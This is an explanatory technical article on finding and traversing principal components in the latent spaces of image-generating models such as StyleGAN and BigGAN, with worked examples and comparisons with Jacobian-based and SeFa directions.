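# Exploring the latent spaces of image-generating models along principal components

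## Latent codes, principal components and traversals

An image-generating model is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The list is the picture's latent code, and the space of all such lists is the model's latent space. A code usually has hundreds of entries, though some models use hundreds of thousands. The model's designers do not assign meanings to individual entries, such as making one control hair colour. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its pictures resemble a large collection of example images, and the correspondence between codes and pictures is a by-product.

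One way to study that correspondence is to change a code a little at a time and look at the resulting images. In a space of 512 dimensions, this requires choosing a direction. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method from 1901, provides candidates by finding the directions along which a collection of codes varies most. A traversal is the series of images that the model produces as a code moves in steps along a path, here a straight line in one of those directions. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) followed one such direction in a model of portrait photographs and found that the apparent gender of the face changed as the head turned.

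### From code to image

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other, a generator and a discriminator. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers, called the latent code, and computes an image G(z). The discriminator takes an image from either the training collection or G and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify images correctly and the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. At the theoretical optimum, the generated images follow the same distribution as the training images, and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. To make a new image, a user draws a new z and runs the generator once. In the GAN described in *Unsupervised Representation Learning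 with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015), z has 100 entries and the generated image is 64 by 64 pixels.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) describes StyleGAN, a GAN with two latent spaces. An eight-layer "mapping network" converts a random vector z of 512 numbers into a second vector w of the same length. The space of w vectors is called W space. The rest of the generator starts from a learned constant and draws the picture through 18 layers, and w sets the strength of the image features at each layer. Either vector can serve as the latent code, because z determines w and w determines the picture, except for fine detail such as the placement of single hairs, which separate noise inputs control.

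A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder and a generator, which is called the decoder. In the version that Kingma and Welling (2013) set out in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the encoder takes an image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the code. The program draws a code z from the distribution they define, and the decoder turns z back into an image. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from the standard Gaussian. Generating a new image requires only the decoder, which takes a z drawn from the standard Gaussian. In *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, Asperti and Tonelli (2022) describe the role of a GAN's generator as directly comparable to that of the VAE decoder. However, a GAN has no encoder, so finding the code of an existing photograph takes an extra procedure called inversion.

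A diffusion model starts from an image-sized array of random noise and removes the noise in steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed training images with Gaussian noise at 1,000 levels, the last of which leaves almost nothing of the image, and trained a single network to predict the noise at every level. To generate an image, the program draws pure noise x_T, with T = 1,000, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this at each earlier level until it reaches the finished image x_0.

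The latent code is less obvious here. The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a little fresh noise after every step but the last, so the same x_T can produce very different images. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* that this noise is optional. Without it, the same trained network always maps a given x_T to the same image, so x_T becomes a latent code in the same sense as a GAN's z. They also found that images generated from the same x_T have similar high-level features regardless of the number of steps. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) calls the result an "implicit latent space" and encodes real photographs into it by running the steps backwards.

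This space is unwieldy, though, because the code has as many entries as the image. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels needs 196,608 numbers, whereas StyleGAN uses 512 for a picture with sixteen times as many pixels. The noisy arrays between an image and pure noise are not much more promising. According to *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021), they record the gradual degradation of the image and carry little meaning. Researchers can also work with a network's activations, which are the numbers its inner layers compute, and the term latent space also covers activations when they are used in place of the code.

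### Principal components, with an example by hand

In a large set of codes from one model, the variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix C has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The variance of the codes along any vector v of length 1 is vᵀCv.

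An eigenvector v of the covariance matrix C is a vector that C only scales, so that Cv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components of the data. They are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue equals the variance along its eigenvector. The first principal component has the largest eigenvalue, and no direction has more variance. Each later component has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, and the explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by that total.

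Two dimensions are enough to see the whole calculation. Suppose the codes have two entries, with mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix

C = [[5, 2], [2, 2]].

The first entry has variance 5, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 2. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix C solve (5 − λ)(2 − λ) − 4 = 0, or λ² − 7λ + 6 = 0, so they are 6 and 1. Multiplying C by (2, 1) gives (12, 6), which is 6 times (2, 1). The first principal component is therefore v = (2, 1)/√5, where dividing by √5 gives the vector length 1. The second is (1, −2)/√5, which C leaves unchanged.

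The total variance is 7, whether we add the variances along the coordinate axes (5 + 2) or along the principal components (6 + 1). The first component explains 6/7 of it, about 86 percent, and one standard deviation along it is √6, about 2.45. The variance is lower in other directions, such as the horizontal axis, where it is 5, and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, where it is 5.5.

The vector (−2, −1)/√5 satisfies the same equation as (2, 1)/√5, so the sign of a component is arbitrary. PCA uses only the codes, not the images, so a direction that explains 86 percent of the variance in the codes need not explain 86 percent of the visible differences between the images.

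### Traversals

A traversal starts from one code z₀ and moves it in a straight line:

z(a) = z₀ + a·s·v.

Here v is a unit vector in the chosen direction, s is the standard deviation of the codes along it, and a is the position of a slider. When v points along a principal component, it is called a principal direction. Each value of a gives one code, which the generator turns into one image. With the component from the example and the starting code (1, 3), a = 1 gives roughly (3.19, 4.10) and a = −2 gives roughly (−3.38, 0.81). The same formula works in StyleGAN's W space with w in place of z.

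The factor s makes slider positions comparable across components. A move of three units might be tiny along a component with a standard deviation of 10 but enormous along one with a standard deviation of 0.1. A displacement of two standard deviations (a = 2) is fairly large but still ordinary along either component, provided the codes roughly follow a bell curve. The sliders in the program that Härkönen and colleagues released use these units.

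A traversal is usually shown as a row of images, with the original in the middle if the slider moves equally far in both directions. Rows like this have appeared since the first GANs, when Goodfellow and colleagues printed one in which a handwritten 1 becomes a 5. Radford and colleagues later printed rows of bedrooms, including one in which a windowless room gradually gains a giant window. Both groups used interpolation, which follows a path between codes with endpoints fixed in advance. A traversal along a principal direction needs only a starting code, and whoever runs it sees what the images at the ends show only after generating them.

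For a pair of components the row becomes a grid, with one slider running across and the other running down:

z(a, b) = z₀ + a·s₁·v₁ + b·s₂·v₂.

Kingma and Welling published an early two-way grid for a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space. Their grid sampled the entire space, with the codes spaced so that each step covered an equal share of the Gaussian's probability along its axis. A grid in a 512-dimensional space shows much less, because it is a single flat slice through z₀ in which the other 510 principal coordinates keep their starting values. A different starting image gives a different grid for the same two components.

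PCA is better known for another kind of picture, the scatter plot, in which each existing data point appears as a dot at its first two principal coordinates. In the worked example, the code (3, 1) would sit at 7/√5 (about 3.13) on the first axis and 1/√5 (about 0.45) on the second. A scatter plot needs no generator, so geneticists can use it on human populations, but it shows nothing where there are no data. Dots that are close together on the plot may also be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out.

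In a traversal, the experimenter picks coordinates, computes the corresponding code, which may never have occurred before, and has the generator produce an image from it. Only the coordinate along v changes from one image to the next, so the difference between two neighbouring images is due to that change. But the generator also produces images for codes far from any that occur in normal use, and nothing in the row of images marks where those codes begin.

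### Why the components cannot come from the random input

Principal component analysis does not work on the random vectors z themselves, because their distribution is the same in every direction. The designers fix this distribution, called the prior, before training. In the standard VAE it is the standard Gaussian, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Diffusion models draw x_T from the same distribution. Its density at z is proportional to exp(−|z|²/2), which depends only on the length of z, so rotating the codes leaves the distribution unchanged. Such a distribution is called isotropic.

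The covariance matrix of a standard normal prior is the identity matrix I, and Iv = v for every vector v. Every direction is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and in 512 dimensions each explains 1/512 of the variance, about 0.2 percent. PCA on a finite sample of such codes still returns 512 ranked components, because by chance the sample varies slightly more in some directions than in others. A second sample would produce a different list. The uniform prior of Radford and colleagues also has no preferred directions under PCA, because its coordinates are independent and have equal ranges, which gives them equal variances and zero covariances.

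The generator may well respond very differently to different directions in z. Moving along one may turn the head, while moving along another barely changes the image. The distribution of z does not reflect these differences, so PCA has to be applied to vectors that the model has already transformed.

In the two-dimensional example, reshaping means stretching an isotropic, unit-variance cloud by a factor of √6 along (2, 1)/√5 and leaving the perpendicular direction unchanged. The stretched cloud has covariance matrix [[5, 2], [2, 2]], and PCA recovers the direction and size of the stretch. StyleGAN's mapping network similarly reshapes z into w, but with a learned, nonlinear transformation instead of a single stretch.

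Karras and colleagues give a reason to expect the mapping network's transformation of z into w to be informative. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. Because z follows a fixed distribution, every region where codes regularly fall has to yield a plausible picture, so the correspondence between codes and features has to bend to exclude the missing combination. This bending is one source of entanglement, in which a single direction changes several properties at once. Since w has no fixed distribution to follow, the mapping network can undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues propose that training favours this because realistic images should be easier to generate from a straighter arrangement.

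The cloud of latent codes in W space is far from round. Härkönen and colleagues found that in StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first 100 of 512 components explain 85 percent of the variance, compared with just under 20 percent if the cloud were isotropic. BigGAN has no W space, so they took the components from the activations of its first linear layer, the earliest point at which the distribution is no longer isotropic.

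Training a VAE pushes the overall distribution of its encoder's codes towards a standard Gaussian. If the match were exact, the codes would vary equally in every direction and PCA could not single any out. Asperti and Tonelli list the remaining mismatch as a known problem of VAEs, so the codes of real images can still vary more in some directions than in others. In a diffusion model, the initial noise x_T is isotropic by design, so the principal components have to be computed from activations inside the network.

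### The question that a row of images raises

In an early interpretation of such rows, Radford and colleagues took sharp transitions between neighbouring images as a sign that the model had memorised its training pictures. If objects appear and disappear in sensible ways along the path, they argued, the model has learned relevant representations of its subject.

In a principal traversal, the direction comes from the statistics of the codes and the pictures come from the generator, but a person looking at the row of images decides that it shows "age" or "head pose". A smooth, nameable change could mean that the model represents that property along that line. It could also reflect which photographs were in the training set, which starting image the experimenter picked, or how readily people find a name for a gradual change.

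## Finding and following principal directions in GANs

Before 2020, researchers usually chose a property such as "smile" or "age" before looking for its direction in a trained GAN. They labelled images, or applied a pretrained classifier to generated ones, and then solved for the direction that changed the label. Each new control needed its own supervision, and researchers could find only the controls they thought to look for. In GANSpace, Härkönen and colleagues instead computed directions from the model alone, then moved along each one to see what changed in the images. The method leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of a pretrained GAN can use it.

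### Computing components in StyleGAN

StyleGAN is the easier case, because PCA can run directly on its w vectors. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw N random vectors z from the prior. Härkönen and colleagues used N = 1,000,000.
2. Pass each one through the mapping network M to get w = M(z).
3. Run PCA on the million w vectors. This gives their mean μ and a matrix V whose 512 columns are the principal components, ordered by variance.
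4. Take an image with code w and compute w′ = w + Vx.
5. Run the rest of the generator on w′.

The vector x holds one slider value per component, and each entry is zero until the user moves its slider. If only x_k is non-zero, the formula adds x_k times the k-th column of V to the code, which is the straight-line traversal w₀ + a·s·v with x_k = a·s. Moving several sliders adds their displacements together.

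The large sample helps because a covariance matrix for 512 coordinates has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate. In a small sample, the later components would mostly reflect chance. A million codes take up about 2 gigabytes, but the program does not need to hold them all at once because it uses incremental PCA, which updates the components batch by batch. The example commands that Härkönen and colleagues published with their code use batches of 10,000. The whole computation took about two minutes on a fairly high-end desktop PC.

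Plain PCA in W space gave better results than applying PCA to the activations of StyleGAN's later layers and transferring the result back to w.

### Carrying components back to z in BigGAN

BigGAN, which has no W space, generates pictures of a chosen class, such as huskies, from a class vector and a random vector z. Härkönen and colleagues held the class vector fixed, drew random codes z_j, and recorded the activations y_j that the first linear layer produced from them. These are long vectors. In a version of BigGAN for small images, the layer's output is a 4 by 4 grid with 1,536 numbers at each position, or 24,576 in all, according to Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*. PCA on the activations gives their mean μ, a matrix V of leading components, and the coordinates of each sample:

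x_j = Vᵀ(y_j − μ).

The components are now directions in the space of activations, whereas the input that a user controls is z. Least-squares regression makes the connection. Write x_jk for the k-th coordinate of sample j. The direction in z that corresponds to component k is

u_k = argmin_u Σ_j ‖u·x_jk − z_j‖².

In words, u_k is the vector that comes closest, on average, to reproducing each code z_j when multiplied by that code's coordinate on component k. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

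u_k = Σ_j x_jk z_j / Σ_j x_jk².

The direction u_k is a weighted sum of the random codes. Codes with a large positive coordinate pull u_k towards them, codes with a negative coordinate push it away, and codes with a coordinate near zero have little effect. The fit is poor for any single code, since one number cannot reproduce a whole vector. This does not make u_k inaccurate, because the parts of z unrelated to component k average out over a large sample.

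Four codes are enough to check the formula by hand. Suppose the codes (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have coordinates 2, −2, 1 and −1 on some component. The sum of the codes weighted by their coordinates is (4, 2), and the sum of the squared coordinates is 10, so u = (0.4, 0.2). The coordinate of a code z is 2z₁ + z₂, and moving z by u raises it by exactly 1, so one unit on the slider is one unit along the component. Editing then works as in StyleGAN, with z′ = z + Ux, where the columns of U are the directions u_k.

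Härkönen and colleagues reported that this computation took about 1.5 hours on BigGAN512-deep, the version for 512-pixel images. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues reported 14 hours, compared with 327 milliseconds for their own method, which computes directions from the layer's weights without sampling. They also objected that the regression produces directions that are not perpendicular. The regression does not force them to be, but the u_k are perpendicular if the layer is strictly linear, z is isotropic and the sample is unlimited, so any deviation at the first layer should be small. The objection is stronger for components taken from deeper, nonlinear layers, which Härkönen and colleagues had already found less useful.

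Components computed from the husky class also worked on other classes. Component 0 shifted the object and component 6 zoomed in or out in every class tested. Later components still changed the pixels in the same way, but what the change meant depended on the class. For example, a direction that made the picture bluer suggested winter in some classes and night in others.

### Layer-wise edits

Most of the examples in GANSpace come from StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs with faces in roughly the same position. Härkönen and colleagues found that when a principal component of this model combined several effects, they could often separate the effects by moving along the component at only some of the generator's layers.

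Normally, all 18 layers receive the same w. A layer-wise edit adds the displacement only to the copies of w that go to the chosen layers. The same displacement has different effects at different layers because early layers largely fix the composition of the picture, while later ones affect more local properties such as colour and texture.

The notation E(vᵢ, j–k) means a move along component vᵢ at layers j to k. Components and layers are both numbered from zero, so v₁ is the second component and layers 0–2 are the first three. E(v₂, all) is a move along v₂ at every layer, and E(uᵢ, j–k) is the same kind of edit with a direction uᵢ in z.

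Applied at all layers, v₁ mixes head rotation with gender. Applying it only at layers 0–2, written E(v₁, 0–2), gives a fairly pure rotation that changes gender expression and identity much less, so most of the unwanted change must enter through layer 3 and later. Component v₄ changes age, hairstyle and lighting together, and E(v₄, 5–17) leaves out the early layers and keeps the lighting change. Some later components have surprisingly specific effects at the right layers, such as E(v₁₀, 7–8) for hair colour and E(v₁₁, 0–4) for the height of the hair above the forehead.

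A code with a separate w for each layer has 18 × 512 = 9,216 entries, and the space of such codes is called W+. Every layer-wise edit moves a code out of W and into W+, where none of the million sampled codes lay. StyleGAN handles this reasonably well because its training sometimes feeds different w vectors to different layers. BigGAN isn't trained this way, but it does feed z into intermediate layers as well as the first, and Härkönen and colleagues modified it so that each of these inputs could vary separately. They judged the results "more entangled" than StyleGAN's, but still found edits that change the lushness of foliage, the time of day and the amount of cloud.

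In a label like E(v₁, 0–2), v₁ is computed from the statistics of the codes, while a person chooses the layer range after looking at the images. Eighteen layers allow 171 unbroken ranges, so a model with 512 components has 87,552 candidate edits. The published edits are ones that people chose because they liked the results. The viewer released with the method supports this search with a slider for each component, settings for the first and last layer, and a way to name and save edits.

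### What the components of W space contain

In all the models that Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes of layout and viewpoint occurred only in about the first 20 components. Later components changed the object's appearance, the background and small details, although there is no mathematical reason why changes of pose should rank ahead of changes of colour. In the face model, the geometric changes were all rotations, and all within the first three components. No component moved the face sideways, which makes sense because the training photographs are carefully aligned.

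The variance falls off quickly. After the face model's first 100 components, which hold the 85 percent already mentioned, the next 100 add only 7.5 percentage points and the 200 after those another 6. To see what the small components contribute, Härkönen and colleagues took random codes and kept only the first K coordinates:

w ← μ + V_K V_Kᵀ(w − μ).

Here V_K contains the first K columns of V, and the discarded coordinates take their average values. With K = 0, every code produces the same mean face. With K = 100, nearly all the overall details of the original faces returned, and the other 412 components only slightly adjusted shape and tone. In this model, then, components that explain more of the variance in the codes also cause roughly more visible change, at least when comparing the first hundred with the rest.

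Härkönen and colleagues also tested whether the principal coordinates are independent. PCA guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If x is symmetric around zero, for example, x and x² have zero covariance although x determines x². The researchers drew another million codes, computed their principal coordinates, and measured the mutual information between pairs of coordinates, which is the number of bits learned about one coordinate by knowing the other. It was never more than 0.3 bits, while the entropy of a single coordinate, its total information, was between 6.9 and 8.7 bits. Knowing one coordinate therefore gives at most about 4 percent of the information in another.

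The true mutual information is probably lower than the estimate, which came from a histogram of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. That is as many cells as samples, and sparse histograms tend to overstate mutual information. However, testing coordinates in pairs cannot rule out dependence among three or more at once.

The distribution of each coordinate has a single peak and looks close to a bell curve, with some asymmetry visible only on a logarithmic scale. Härkönen and colleagues found no separate clusters in any of their StyleGAN2 models. The mapping network could have produced clusters, for example for faces with and without glasses, and a straight path between them would then have crossed a gap. The researchers suggested that a simple procedure could replace the eight-layer mapping network by drawing each principal coordinate separately and adding up the results.

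The properties visible in the images can depend on each other even when the coordinates of the latent codes are independent. For example, GANSpace documents combinations of edits that the face model does not render.

### The control with random directions

Moving a latent code far enough in any direction changes the image, so a row of changing images does not by itself show that PCA has found anything special. To test whether it had, Härkönen and colleagues took one code from a StyleGAN2 model trained on cats and split its 512 principal coordinates into the first eight and the remaining 504.

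They fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant, while the cat's appearance and the background varied. Then they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest. The colours and general appearance stayed roughly constant, while the camera and the cat's orientation varied.

They repeated both halves of the experiment with random axes in place of the principal components. Fixing eight random coordinates and randomising the others changed almost everything, and doing the reverse changed almost nothing.

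Part of this contrast comes from a difference in variance. Eight random directions out of 512 contain on average 8/512 of the variance, about 1.6 percent, so randomising them should have little effect. The first eight principal components contain far more by construction. A stricter control would have given the random directions the same variance as the components. The supplement to GANSpace comes close to this by showing sets of 20 random directions, scaled up until their effects are visible. Each direction changed a mixture of pose and appearance, without separating the two.

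The first half of the experiment is also hard to explain by size. Changing the 504 later coordinates thoroughly altered the cat and its background but left the pose the same. If these coordinates differed from the earlier ones only in size, I would expect the pose to change a little along with everything else.

The experiment shows that one group of components mostly controls pose and another mostly controls appearance, but it does not show that each component controls a single factor. Rotating the first eight axes among themselves leaves the eight-dimensional space they span unchanged, so fixing or randomising all eight together gives the same images as before. The experiment would therefore give the same result even if each of these axes mixed head turn, tilt and camera height.

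The separation of geometry from style also depends on the training set. According to the supplement, when all the objects in a set are in the same position, the first few components often change style as well as geometry, and randomising them changes the subject's identity. In the face model, for example, the first component mainly controls gender.

### Judging the edits

GANSpace compares its edits with those of earlier supervised methods only visually, for zoom and shift in BigGAN and for facial attributes in StyleGAN. Some pairs looked very similar. Overall, the PCA edits tended to be slightly more entangled, though in one case they were less so. This is a strong result for a method that uses no labels, but the researchers searched by hand for the edit that corresponded to each supervised one. The comparison therefore shows that counterparts exist among the thousands of candidates, but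 it gives little evidence of how often a component and layer range chosen without inspecting the results would give a clean edit.

Later groups did use human raters, each time to support a competing method of their own. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) reports a study in which people rated each method's top ten directions for disentanglement on a scale from 1 to 5. The new method scored 49 percent higher than its closest competitor, and GANSpace was among the methods it beat. Its inventors attribute this to using StyleGAN's individual style channels instead of W space. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) also reports a user study that favoured its own method, SeFa, over GANSpace.

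*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) has the most informative test because it reports results for each property separately. Twenty people each saw edits of five random faces, 100 faces in all, and ranked the methods by how convincing the edit was and how little else it changed. GANSpace did about as well as the new method on head rotation, but clearly worse on smile, hair colour, age, baldness and race. Its gender direction also changed the person's age.

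That pattern fits the cat experiment, where pose separated well from appearance but the results gave no sign that individual aspects of appearance would separate from one another. Even pose does not always separate fully from appearance. *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* (2021) shows that in ProgGAN, an older network without a W space, a GANSpace direction for "pitch" (the up-and-down tilt of the head) also changes hair colour.

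People who use raw components as controls have the same difficulty. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 students to recreate pictures of wild animals using sliders for the top eight principal components of a StyleGAN2 model, and also using an interface the researchers had designed. The students reached similar accuracy with both. They found the sliders good for fine adjustments but somewhat opaque, because some changed several features at once and some overlapped in their effects. A few students also found the lower sliders harder to interpret than the upper ones.

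### Uses since 2025

Some recent work uses principal components as coordinates for a computer search, so nobody has to name them. DragGAN is an editing program in which the user marks a point on a picture, such as a dog's nose, and where it should go. An optimiser then adjusts the latent code in small steps until the point arrives. In *DragGANSpace*, Odendaal, Kaushik and Halverson (2025) ran PCA on W+ codes and had the optimiser adjust between 64 and 512 principal coordinates instead of the original entries. They tested it on a StyleGAN2 model of dog faces, editing the first 3, 6 or 12 layers and trying three learning rates, which set the size of the optimiser's steps. A run ended when the point came within 10 pixels of its target or after 150 steps.

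With edits at the first three layers, the average times in seconds over three random seeds were:

| Coordinates | Learning rate 0.002 | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.7 | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| 64 components | target not reached | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| 128 components | target not reached | 11.0 | 6.8 |
| 256 components | target not reached | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| 512 components | target not reached | 7.8 | 17.4 |

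Odendaal and colleagues' own figures do not support their conclusion that PCA consistently reduces the total time. Across all three choices of layers, PCA was faster in all twelve configurations at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.05 it was slower in eight of the twelve, and at 0.002 it never reached the target, whereas the original coordinates did. With each version at its best setting, the gap shrinks to 6.5 seconds against 7.8, measured on three seeds.

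Fewer dimensions also seem unlikely to explain the gain. PCA with 512 components, the full length of w, should discard nothing, yet it cut the time from 41.9 seconds to 6.5 at twelve layers and a learning rate of 0.1. Changing the axes can save time without reducing the number of dimensions because the optimiser, AdamW, scales its steps separately for each coordinate.

Odendaal and colleagues found that the relative sizes of the components stayed the same however many layers they included, and took this as a sign of how StyleGAN builds up features. The result may instead come from how they sampled the codes. If they sampled in the ordinary way, every layer received the same w, and stacking L identical copies multiplies every eigenvalue by L without changing the proportions. They also used only 1,000 samples, a thousandth of the number in GANSpace, so their later components are probably quite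 noisy.

In a second experiment, they edited pictures of dogs along principal directions and then searched a separate cat model for the closest match. Changes to background and fur colour carried over to the cats, but changes to facial expression mostly did not.

Other researchers have applied the procedure beyond GANs. *Deciphering galaxy images using machine vision* (2025) applies PCA to the codes of a VAE trained on galaxies, because their individual entries were entangled and hard to interpret. *PCA-VAE* (2026) builds the principal components into an autoencoder, and reports a coherent change along each of the first five as a slider moves from −2 to 2. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) applies PCA to the set of vectors, or tokens, that represent a person's face in a text-to-image model. Components computed from all the tokens together changed age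 smoothly and affected many parts of the face. Components computed from single tokens had more local effects, and one controlled eye colour. Restricting a direction to part of the model's input seems to help here, much as restricting it to certain layers does in StyleGAN.

Interfaces for designers have partly moved away from PCA. *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users pick contrasting examples, such as orange cats and other cats, and the program subtracts one group's average code from the other's.

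Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) applied this method to genetics in *Bridging the Genotype-Phenotype Gap with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They trained StyleGAN generators on biological images, together with an encoder that finds the W+ code of a real image. They then reversed the traversal formula to compute a picture's coordinate along a direction at a given layer, and treated that number as a trait of the animal or plant, like height or weight. They tested each trait for association with genetic variants, and generated traversals for the directions that passed to see what the traits looked like.

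Liu and colleagues found the directions for human retinas, pigeon irises and rice plants with independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent coordinates. For pigs they used PCA. The 3,803 CT images of the pigs' body fat yielded 5,880 traits per animal, and 795 of the pigs had genetic data. Testing so many traits against 17.8 million variants would produce many false positives by chance, so they set the significance threshold at about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Three regions of the genome met this threshold. Four conventional measurements, including total fat and body length, produced no significant result even at a more lenient threshold.

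One of the three regions contains BMP2, a gene that earlier studies had linked to body size and loin muscle depth. Along the associated direction, the pig's fat deposits and body length changed and its loin gradually became concave. The genetic data were not used to compute the component, so the association is evidence that the coordinate tracks something real about the animals, whatever it is called. Fat, length and body shape still change together along the direction, and the association does not show which of them the gene affects.

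## Directions of greatest spread and directions of greatest effect

PCA ranks directions by how widely the codes spread along them. An alternative is to rank them by effect, meaning how much the output changes per unit step. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, instead searched for directions whose effects a classifier can easily tell apart.

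### An example in which spread and effect disagree

Suppose a model's codes have two entries with covariance matrix C = diag(4, 1), and its generator is the linear map diag(1, 3). The "image" made from the code (w₁, w₂) is then the pair (w₁, 3w₂).

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the codes | 4 | 1 |
| Change in the image per unit step | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the images | 4 | 9 |

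The codes vary most along axis 1, but a unit step along axis 2 changes the image more. The image variance due to each axis equals the variance of the codes along that axis times the square of the effect of a unit step. Axis 2 therefore explains 9/13, or about 69 percent, of the variance in the images, although it explains only 20 percent of the variance in the codes.

The direction of greatest effect does not always account for the most variance in the images. If the codes had variance 16 along axis 1, the image variances would be 16 and 9, so axis 1 would rank first by image variance, although axis 2 has the greater effect. If the codes had variance 0.01 along axis 2, that axis would still rank first by effect, but a unit step along it would be ten standard deviations long. Ranking by effect can therefore pick a direction along which the model's own samples vary little, and a traversal along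 it may consist of pictures that the model would practically never produce.

A property adds little to the spread if it is rare or moves the code only slightly. Suppose that wearing a hat shifts a face's code by a distance d. If half the faces have hats, this contributes d²/4 to the variance in that direction. If 2 percent do, it contributes 0.02 × 0.98 × d², about a thirteenth as much. The hat is just as visible in both cases, but its direction would be much further down the list in the second.

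### Measuring effect with the Jacobian

In a real generator, the effect of a step depends on the starting code. The Jacobian J at a code z₀ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the code's entries. A small step εv along a unit vector v changes the output by about εJv, so the effect per unit step is ‖Jv‖. Its square is vᵀJᵀJv, which has the same form as the variance along v, vᵀCv.

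Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, used the generator's Jacobian, J, to find the directions of greatest effect. A small step along the top eigenvector of JᵀJ changes the output most, and each later eigenvector changes it most among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J, and its singular values give the size of the output change per unit step. The output changes are also perpendicular to each other. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) adds a training penalty that encourages this property for the individual latent entries.

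Ramesh and colleagues measured change in pixels. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, instead used LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network that approximates human judgements of image similarity. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude in the GANs they examined. In BigGAN, 10 of 256 directions accounted for 99 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues.

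This unevenness is hard to see by sampling random directions. The squared effect of a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues, so most random directions have similar effects. Wang and Ponce calculated that the variance of the squared effect across random directions is 2/(n + 2) times the variance among the eigenvalues, where n is the number of dimensions. For 512 dimensions, the ratio is 1/257.

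In a StyleGAN2 face model, 7 directions accounted for 99 percent of the eigenvalue sum in the latent space Z, compared with 153 in the latent space W. The generator therefore responds more evenly to changes in w than to changes in z, because the mapping network has already done part of the stretching.

In the two-axis example, suppose the codes come from an isotropic z through a mapping network that multiplies by diag(2, 1). A unit step in z then changes the image by 2 along axis 1 and by 3 along axis 2, so the image variances are the squares, 4 and 9. Effect measured in z includes the spread that the mapping network creates, while effect measured in w leaves it out. This gives one reason PCA can work well in W space. If the generator responded equally to every direction of w, ranking directions by spread would give the same order as ranking them by image variance. The response is only partly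 even, though. In a StyleGAN2 cat model, 23 directions of W account for 99 percent of it.

A large effect does not make a direction easy to interpret. Wang and Ponce showed 185 people sets of five images, each changed along the same direction. The directions were the top ten eigenvectors, the bottom ten, or random ones perpendicular to the top 15.

| | Top ten | Random | Bottom ten |
|---|---|---|---|
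| Saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Similarity of the five changes (1–9) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing the change (1–9) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The top directions did this well with steps 5 to 10 times smaller than the others. But people found their effects no easier to describe than those of the random directions.

### SeFa: directions from the weights

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* introduced SeFa, which ranks directions by their effect on the generator's first linear layer alone. This layer computes y = Az + b, where A is its weight matrix and b is a constant vector. Moving z by αn changes y by αAn, whatever the starting code. SeFa looks for the unit vectors n that make ‖An‖² as large as possible. Setting the derivative of nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1) to zero gives

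AᵀAn = λn.

The directions are therefore the eigenvectors of AᵀA, and each eigenvalue λ equals ‖An‖². This is the Jacobian calculation for a layer whose Jacobian is A at every code. It needs no samples and takes less than a second per model.

In StyleGAN, each layer has its own matrix for turning w into the strengths of its image features. SeFa stacks the matrices of the chosen layers into one matrix A, so AᵀA is the sum of the corresponding products for each layer. A user can therefore compute a new set of directions for each group of layers, whereas GANSpace applies the same components to different layers. In a model of cars, the bottom layers gave directions for rotation, the middle ones for shape and the top ones for colour. Ten annotators looked at the top 50 directions for the car model's bottom two layers. They found that only ten had an obvious effect, and they also judged ten to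 be meaningful.

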